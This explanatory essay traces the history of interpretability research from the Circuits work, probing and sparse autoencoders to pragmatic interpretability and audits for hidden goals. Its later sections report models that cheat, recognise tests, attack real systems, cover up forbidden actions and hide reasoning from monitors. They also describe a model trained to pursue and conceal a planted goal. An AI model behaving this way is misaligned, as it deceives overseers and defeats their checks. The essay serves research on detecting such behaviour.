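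- They read the weights leading into the neurons and found an arrangement that would detect curves. Later neurons used the results to detect circles and spirals.
- They set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own explanation, and it behaved much like the original.

Together, these tests are much stronger than judging whether a saliency map looks sensible. The last one in particular would probably have failed if the explanation had been badly wrong. However, a curve detector is a tiny part of a network, and some neurons were much harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, a researcher has 25 possible relationships to untangle.

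Olah and colleagues also proposed a different way to judge interpretability research. They noted that some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, and suggested studying networks as biologists study organisms, by making falsifiable claims about them. For example, anyone who understood a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. This standard tests whether an explanation is true, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim's experiments with people tested whether it was useful.

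*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of research on language models, credits Olah with coining the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits series. Olah has confirmed that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust after work such as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. At the time, interpretability in machine learning mostly meant saliency maps for image classifiers. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. Within computer vision, the new name therefore marked a real change of method.

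The Circuits series continued until 2021, with articles such as *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). By then, several of the researchers had moved to Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had left OpenAI with Olah to start the company. He recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they made mechanistic interpretability central to Anthropic's direction and focused it on language models. In 2021, Anthropic's researchers described their aim as reverse-engineering transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

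One of their early discoveries was how a language model continues a repeated pattern. After the sequence A B A B A, the model predicts B because components called induction heads locate an earlier A and identify what came after it.

### Probing, and the researchers who were already there

Many researchers were already working on the interpretability of language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, had been publishing analyses of what networks learned about grammar since at least 2016. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020, the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

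One of their main methods was probing, which tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. In *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Run the trained network f on many inputs xᵢ and record its activations hᵢ at one layer.
2. Label each input with the property of interest, yᵢ.
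3. Train a small classifier g, the probe, to predict the property from the activations alone. This means minimising the total error, Σ L(g(hᵢ), yᵢ), without changing the network.
4. Test the probe on inputs that it has not seen.

For the sentence "The cat meows for dinner", yᵢ might be the part of speech of each word. If a probe correctly labels "cat" as a noun and "meows" as a verb, and does as well on new sentences, this suggests that the activations contain information about grammar.

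The same method could show whether the hiring model preserves information about applicants' sex, which is not one of its inputs. Suppose its developers take the larger version, with two layers of 100 neurons, and record the activations of the second layer for thousands of applicants. They then train a linear probe, which multiplies each of the 100 activations by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the applicant is a woman if the total is above some threshold. If the probe predicts sex far better than chance, the network must have preserved information about it from the other inputs, probably including months out of work.

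This would not show that the model used the information to score anyone, because the network might carry information that doesn't affect the scores. To find out, the developers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the scores changed. A very flexible probe can also learn the answer itself, so its success may reveal little about the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a long argument about this. Simple linear probes are less able to memorise the answers, but they miss information that the network stores in more complicated ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that, without careful design, many probes appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's activations. NLP researchers responded by developing better comparisons and by altering activations to see the effects.

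### Forums, funding and the clash

Mechanistic interpretability researchers entered this area with little knowledge of the earlier work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, and took up the work because they thought language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing at all, because they thought the results could help others build dangerous AI. Olah accepted that interpretability might speed up AI development, but expected the benefits to outweigh this.

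The newcomers also had their own training and funding. Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has been a major way into interpretability for people without a background in machine learning. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had requested interpretability proposals by November 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals.

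When the two groups began to meet at academic conferences after 2022, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were repeating old work. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of research on its subject. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing". The reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often started in 2021 or 2022, so a new researcher could easily have missed earlier work.

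Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the split was a historical accident. In their account, Olah's approach was new in computer vision, but when it moved to language, its goals and methods continued existing work. Saphra and Wiegreffe came from the NLP side of the dispute, and some of their evidence is complaints on social media. But a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, supports their argument. Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and described the difference as partly one of culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with the technique, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input to see what changes.

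The boundary became less clear when mechanistic interpretability researchers started using gradients to measure the importance of parts of a network. Gradients were the basis of the saliency maps that Olah's term had been meant to exclude. Meanwhile, many NLP researchers began to call their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe thought this was partly because students wanted to work on the subject and funders wanted to pay for it.

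### Did the field change its goals?

Davies and Khakzar compare the change to the cognitive revolution in psychology, when researchers who had studied only behaviour began to study the mind. They argue that saliency maps and similar methods suited models that sorted things into categories, because people wanted to know why a photograph or loan application had received a particular label. Language models can do many tasks, so, on this view, researchers in the same field became more interested in what the models had learned in general.

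This explains the change in methods well, but the change in purpose less well. Many researchers studied networks' internals to learn about grammar, without worrying that the networks might be deceiving them. Davies and Khakzar themselves note that saliency maps and the study of individual neurons arose at about the same time, and they consider the two approaches complementary.

Publication counts suggest that explainable AI continued alongside the newer work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for the names of both fields. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted topics in about 80,800 papers from five leading AI conferences.

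| Publications | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence", Web of Science | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | not counted |
| "Mechanistic interpretability", Web of Science | 3 | 9 | 23 | not counted |
| Mechanistic interpretability, five AI conferences | not given | 13 | 27 | 100 |

Publications on explainable AI in Web of Science more than doubled in two years. Those on mechanistic interpretability grew faster, but in 2024 there were still about 85 publications on explainable AI for each one on mechanistic interpretability. The 100 conference papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025 were only about 0.5% of the 19,800 papers that the five conferences accepted. The number of papers at these conferences on interpretability in general reached 4.4 times its 2022 level at some point between 2023 and 2025, while the total number of papers grew 2.3-fold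 by 2025.

These figures greatly understate how much mechanistic work there was. Web of Science doesn't cover the forums and blogs where much of it appeared, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that many relevant papers never use the term. *Mechanist* (2026) collected about 13,000 relevant papers and blog posts, but it used a much broader definition, so its total can't be compared directly with the others. Still, this undercount can't explain the growth in explainable AI.

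The evidence therefore better fits the idea that a second community arrived than the idea that existing researchers changed their goals. People who wanted explanations for doctors, borrowers and regulators continued to work on them. Most of those who wanted to audit AI systems for hidden goals came from elsewhere, and they brought money, support from AI companies and the enthusiasm of students. Olah doesn't fit neatly into either account, because he was writing about AI safety in 2016, before he published "Feature Visualization". The NLP researchers who adopted the new name kept their earlier motives, which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as curiosity, social responsibility and a wish for better tools.

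### Amodei's target

Amodei's 2025 essay shows how far the new purpose had spread from the forums. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he thought behaviour was unreliable evidence of deception. He compared asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but is not a dependable test. He also acknowledged that nobody had found solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions. He thought this was partly because researchers couldn't catch models thinking deceitful thoughts, which left the two sides of the debate to argue over vague theories.

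Anthropic had by then tried a larger version of Olah's auditing game. One team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Amodei was also encouraged by sparse autoencoders. They had helped Anthropic find more than 30 million features in one of its models, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion.

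Amodei also gave older reasons for interpretability in the essay. He noted that lenders could not use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law required an explanation, and said that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage in industries that valued explanations. But he considered the work urgent because he forecast that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He thought it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems worked.

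He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic aimed to reach a similar point by 2027, when it wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems", apparently because the systems it needed to inspect might be built before 2030. It would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had succeeded, because nobody can calculate what share of a model's problems a method detects without knowing how many it missed.

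## How far did complete reverse-engineering get, and why did leading laboratories lower that aim?

Anthropic's 2027 goal depended on methods for working out what a language model computes. The most ambitious plan was still Olah's, which was to read a network as a programmer reads code, and to cover enough of it to explain every important behaviour.

Researchers have come close to completely reverse-engineering very small networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle, as on a clock face, and to add the angles using trigonometry. In real language models, researchers usually explained one narrow behaviour at a time. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and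 John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the answer to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words, but this did not explain what those heads do in other sentences.

### More features than neurons

The neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs was an early sign that complete reverse-engineering would be difficult. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. The leading explanation for them was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a pattern of activity across several neurons.

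Suppose a network has to record whether a text is in French, whether it concerns money and whether it contains computer code. It has only two activations for this, which for simplicity can be negative. It can still give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

French = (1, 0)

money = (−0.5, 0.87)

code = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network adds the directions of a text's features and stores the resulting two numbers. To check for one feature, a later layer multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

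| Features in the text | Stored numbers | Reading for French, money, code |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and money | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly, two that appear together are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if the features are rare. If each appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 1% of the texts with any of the features have more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, the figure is 57%. Large networks have much more room, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored extra features in this way when the features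 were rare.

In the example, neither number can be interpreted by itself. The first is positive for French and negative for both money and code, so a researcher who studied it alone would find a confusing mix of topics.

However, a neuron that responds to unrelated features does not prove that a network has more features than neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. For example, a network with two neurons could store only two features, French and money, in the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Its first neuron would respond to both, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

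### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers need another way to find the right directions. From 2023, their main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, including a 1996 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field.

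For a list of activations h, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

and training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here f records how strongly each dictionary item is active, and it has many more entries than h. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one item and has length 1, and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the original activations. The first term of L penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises the use of dictionary items, so most entries of f stay at zero.

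Suppose the dictionary contains only the three directions from the example, and λ is 0.1. A French text gives h = (1, 0). The SAE could reconstruct this perfectly by setting the French item to 1, but the loss is lowest at 0.95, where it is 0.0975. The penalty for using items therefore makes reconstructions slightly too weak.

The problem is worse for a text that is both in French and about money. With those two items, the SAE minimises its loss by setting each to 0.9, which gives 0.19. If the dictionary also had an item for "French text about money", pointing along (0.5, 0.87), using that item alone would lower the loss to 0.0975. Training can therefore favour a compound item that the network never used as a unit. Barez and colleagues list several such faults that researchers have found in practice: items that split or absorb one another, duplicates, items that never activate, and dictionaries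 that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

### Anthropic's dictionaries and circuits

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The dictionary they studied most closely had about 4,000 items, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal language. Most of the items were far easier to describe than the neurons.

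The following year, Adly Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items on activations from the middle of the network. One item responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. Others responded to flattery, deception and security flaws in code. When the researchers held the bridge item's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Changing an item and seeing a predictable effect is better evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the item influences what the model does.

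The dictionaries were far from complete. About 65% of the items in the largest one never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found items for only about 60% of them. Anthropic expected that finding all of Claude's features with this method would take far more computing power than it took to train Claude.

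A dictionary also doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for finding these links. Researchers trained a relative of the SAE to predict what the neurons in each layer contribute to later layers. They put it in place of the neurons to get a replacement model made of readable features. Then they graphed how these features affected one another on a single prompt.

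They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet in another test, features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of the second line.

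These were among the successes. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they tested a smaller model, its replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To make each graph match the real model, they added the difference back as error terms, which nobody could interpret.

### Scoring a dictionary

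Researchers compared dictionaries on two numbers: how many items were active at a time, and how much error remained in the reconstruction. A new design counted as progress if it reduced the error without using more items. A common way to express the error was the share of the model's performance that survived when researchers replaced its activations with the reconstructions:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

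L_model is the model's ordinary error at predicting text, L_zero is its error when the activations are set to zero, and L_SAE is its error when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the activations. If these are 2.0, 10.0 and 2.2, the dictionary recovers 97.5% of the loss.

This sounds nearly complete, but setting the activations to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million items on GPT-4 and used a more revealing comparison, with models trained using less computing power. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A reconstruction with a small numerical error can therefore lack much of what distinguishes a strong model from a weak one, and an auditor would have no reason to assume that the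 dictionary had captured a hidden goal.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described how this affected their team at Google DeepMind. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to find a readable form of any activation. Some of their designs reduced the reconstruction error, but they didn't know how low the error needed to be, or what a lower error implied about an SAE's usefulness. They concluded that they would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim had given a similar warning about unvalidated proxies in 2017.

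### Beaten by a linear probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported the results of such a test in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. SAEs seemed well suited to this because a classifier made of a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, such as the word "Posting" in the atheism classifier that LIME exposed.

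Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using one dictionary item couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 items could, and it did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the probes on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE on more chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than those trained on the original activations, which suggests that the dictionary had lost information about harmful intent. The team stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs.

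*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from the same year, reached a similar conclusion with 113 datasets. The researchers made the problems hard in ways that should have favoured SAEs, such as by providing few examples or mislabelling some of them. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers said they had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough simple method for comparison. Newer SAE designs had lower reconstruction errors but were not reliably better at these tasks.

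However, these tests for known properties favor probes, the older method from NLP, because researchers can only train a probe for a property they have already thought of. Nanda and colleagues still considered SAEs powerful for finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers had used SAEs to discover, for example, that models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a person or place. The negative results are therefore good evidence against using SAEs to detect known properties, but much weaker evidence against using them for exploration.

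### DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

By December 2025, DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda and colleagues called their new approach pragmatic interpretability. They start from a problem whose solution would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks. They then choose a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and stands in for a goal nobody can measure yet.

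For example, developers will want future models to behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. Researchers can't experiment on those models, so they take a current model that behaves better when it recognises a test and try to remove the difference. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as anything from an SAE. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying such simple methods first and inventing new ones only when those fail. They also recommend limiting open-ended exploration to a set period, about two weeks in their own team, and then testing any insight on a proxy task.

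They gave several reasons for the change:

- **Models had become more interesting.** Current models sometimes cheat on tasks, recognise tests or appear to scheme, so researchers can study these problems directly.
- **Reverse-engineering had disappointed them.** The error in SAE reconstructions showed no sign of going away. Features could also be spread across several layers, and when researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated and hid its effect.
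- **The methods didn't suit modern models.** Most had been designed to explain how a model produces one token, but an AI agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and use tools along the way.
- **Time might be short.** They wanted results within about ten years, and thought AGI might arrive in two to five.

The first and third reasons would apply even if SAEs had worked better. The second comes from people who had invested heavily in the older approach and had little to gain from calling it disappointing, so their judgement of its progress is more credible. But slow progress does not show that complete understanding is impossible, and they accepted that more time and investment might achieve it. They thought researchers should judge the older approach by its results on tasks, like any other approach, rather than by reconstruction error.

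A proxy task can mislead researchers too. Nanda and colleagues described a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that lied strategically. They therefore asked researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal. The advice is sensible but hard to follow in the case that worried Hubinger and colleagues, because nobody has a confirmed example of a deceptively aligned model to check the proxy against.

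### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote full reverse-engineering. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted its priorities substantially over the past year. The team now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes a model's cognition at different levels of detail.

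One reason was that models' written reasoning was becoming less revealing. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need monitors that read activations to catch misaligned thinking that a model never writes down.

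Models had also begun to cause incidents that needed explaining. Lindsey mentioned cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team had put significant effort into finding the root causes of such behaviour and explaining them to the public. It also wanted to predict how training would affect a model's behaviour in new situations.

Finding root causes is debugging, which was one of the main reasons people wanted interpretability in 2015. Caruana and colleagues wanted to know why a model treated asthma as protective, and Lindsey's team wants to know what Claude was "thinking" when it attacked a real system. In both cases a developer starts with suspicious behavior and works backwards to its cause. The causes are now harder to identify, because an analyst can plot the asthma term on a graph but has to infer a language model's beliefs or motives from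 several kinds of evidence. Still, explaining one incident takes much less evidence than showing that a model has no dangerous goals, which was the promise of complete reverse-engineering.

This change makes the two communities harder to separate. The newer one began with a different purpose but took up one of the older community's aims once its models caused real incidents.

Some of Anthropic's newer tools do not list features at all. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as it does for an SAE, but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so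 the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

### Whether complete understanding is worth pursuing

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that the attempt to reverse-engineer models completely had been a mistake from the start. They thought nobody could compress a model that fills terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists don't predict storms by following individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. They also pointed to a decade of methods, including SAEs, that had raised hopes and then disappointed. They preferred to start with patterns across a whole network that correspond to broad concepts such as honesty, and to use them to monitor and control the model.

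Potts answered sceptics of the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written for an August 2025 meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. He acknowledged that researchers were used to doubt and dismissal, but said that technical innovation had been "incredible" and that the number of success stories was rising fast. This is a fair response to the charge that interpretability produces nothing useful, but a weaker one to the argument about compression, because most of the successes relied on partial explanations. The successes could also support Nanda's view that partial understanding is enough.

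Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Gao (2025), who had worked on the GPT-4 dictionary, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He said that researchers were finding simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits. He thought that when a model's behaviour fitted several explanations, understanding its mechanism would make it much easier to work out what was happening. He compared this to using a debugger instead of adding print statements to a program and guessing from the output. He also expected that researchers who knew why a safety method worked would have a better chance of making it work on future models. According to Barez and colleagues, he proposed measuring progress with loose tests of faithfulness first and stricter ones as methods improved.

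One commenter on Gao's post replied that full human understanding was unattainable if it meant that one person could answer any question about a model, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. This objection might not rule out a weaker aim, which is that a person with enough time could find out what any part of a model does, just as a programmer can with the Linux kernel without remembering all of it.

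Gao and Nanda mainly disagree about how to prepare for models that don't exist yet. Suppose a steering vector stops today's model from recognising tests, but nobody knows why it works. Gao would expect it to be less dependable on the next model. Nanda and colleagues think trying methods on the closest available model is one of the best ways to predict which will work later. Both could be right about different failures. Trial and error works well when problems appear gradually and researchers can see them, but it gives little warning about a model that behaves well until it can cause serious harm.

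Focusing on proxy tasks could also leave researchers with less incentive to understand models. Barez and colleagues warn that relying only on methods that ignore a model's internals would discourage researchers from learning how its failures arise. Similarly, if prompts and simple probes solve today's tasks, researchers who practice pragmatic interpretability may have little reason to develop the tools they would need for a model that can defeat simple probes. However, some proxy tasks, including auditing games, do test understanding.

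*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each of the two camps has noticed something important but also missed something. It proposes training AI assistants to explain other models and scoring their explanations by whether they predict the models' behaviour.

By November 2026, Barez and colleagues could divide the field into six orientations:

| Orientation | Aim | Expected time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
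|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve proxy tasks that matter for safety | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain the whole mechanism | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Describe how mechanisms form during training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and control behaviour by shaping training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
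| Automated | Use AI to find and check explanations | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Both laboratories have moved away from the only approach the researchers rate highly against deception. But that rating describes what a complete explanation could do if one existed, and Barez and colleagues note that the ambitious approach still gets most of its results from small, controlled settings.

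### Back to neurons

As the laboratories lowered their aims, several researchers began to argue that networks were easier to interpret than previously thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations using ordinary neurons could be as sparse as those using SAE features. Their method traces circuits directly through the neurons, so it doesn't require training an SAE and avoids reconstruction errors.

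Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the Circuits articles with Olah and later joined Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that circulated in October 2026. He argued that he and much of the field had misread the original evidence for superposition. In *Zoom In*, he and Olah had described a car feature that seemed to spread across several dog-detecting neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car information, and that he knows of no other published circuit like this one.

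He blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 mostly on its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after he made standard improvements to the architecture without changing the model's size or training data. In language models, he thinks many odd combinations come from neurons whose role gradually expands. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

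In 2023, Anthropic's raters scored the median neuron in the company's one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata preliminarily estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, about 90% of neurons have one main function when they fire in a given direction (positive or negative), about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how strongly a neuron must fire to count and on what counts as one function. A broad enough definition of "related" could make almost any neuron appear to have one function or two related ones.

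Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons. A judge model given a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely resembles what a specialised neuron detects. In a harder test, a model simulated the neuron's activations token by token from its description. When the neuron was firing strongly, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

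These tests are closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation than to the old reconstruction scores, because the description has to predict something. But the 2.9% rise in error is hard to interpret for the same reason an SAE's error was. It is small on average, but nobody knows which abilities it affects.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, revisited the reasons for abandoning neurons. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it made the model more likely to output "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once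 in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* then put neurons through the kind of practical test that SAEs had failed. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. With the help of neurons, Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appeared only to hide it.

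## Can current methods detect misaligned cognition?

Shone and Dunlap's auditor found hidden behaviours with the help of neurons, and the researchers could check its answers because someone had deliberately planted those behaviours. A company that audits a model before release can't check its results this way, because it doesn't know in advance what the model is hiding. The best-known audits up to late 2026 found planted goals, unspoken suspicions of being tested, and signs that a model recognised its own cheating. None found a long-term hidden goal that nobody had planted, which could mean either that there was none or that the methods missed it.

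### What would count as detection

Misaligned cognition means internal goals, beliefs or reasoning that lead a model to act against its developers' intentions, whether or not its output shows them. The evidence an auditor needs depends on whether the auditor claims to have found a goal, a belief or a piece of reasoning.

A claim about a model's goal is partly a prediction of what the model would do in untested situations. An auditor who thinks a model's goal is to get high scores from its graders should be able to describe a new weakness in the grading and predict that the model will exploit it.

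Researchers can't directly observe what a model believes, but they can test a method's reading by changing things that should affect the belief. If the method indicates that a model suspects it is being tested, they can make the scenario more realistic and see whether the reading falls. They can also alter the model's activations directly and see whether it then acts as if its belief had changed.

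Detecting that a model represents an action as forbidden raises the same problem as probing the hiring model, whose activations might contain information about sex that didn't affect anyone's score. A coding assistant that reads an article about cheating will probably represent the concept of cheating, even if it works honestly. A convincing signal would be high when the assistant cheats and low when it only reads about cheating.

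### Four teams and a planted goal

The larger auditing game that Amodei mentioned was a blind experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They used a standard stage of training in which a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgement, scores a chatbot's answers. They made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Then they taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through invented documents and trained it to exploit 47 of them.

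The model also exploited the other five. The only link between the 52 behaviours was the claim that reward models favoured them, so this was good evidence that the model had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit having this goal.

Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. They had to explain one of its odd behaviours and list the others that had the same cause. Only the team without a sample of the training data failed. The other three found the few documents that described the errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it.

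On the fastest team, one researcher used an SAE to find the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that activated. One feature responded to text about errors in reward models. Anthropic's researchers first thought they had extracted a secret from the model, but later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the prompt worked equally well.

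The SAE had a clearer advantage when the researchers started from a symptom, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. When they searched the training data for similar text, they found only more recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward model errors. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that the features helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

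Auditors found some of the useful clues just by talking to the model. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors started a supposedly private note for it to continue, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. In later work, the researchers had the model write both sides of a conversation, and it was less secretive when writing as the user than in its usual role as the assistant.

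The experiment is good evidence that auditors can find a planted goal, but weak evidence that they need interpretability to do it. Anthropic concluded that it could not yet tell whether interpretability would help with audits in practice. A real model's aims may also not come from a small set of documents, in which case auditors could not use the shortcut that helped the three teams.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspicion

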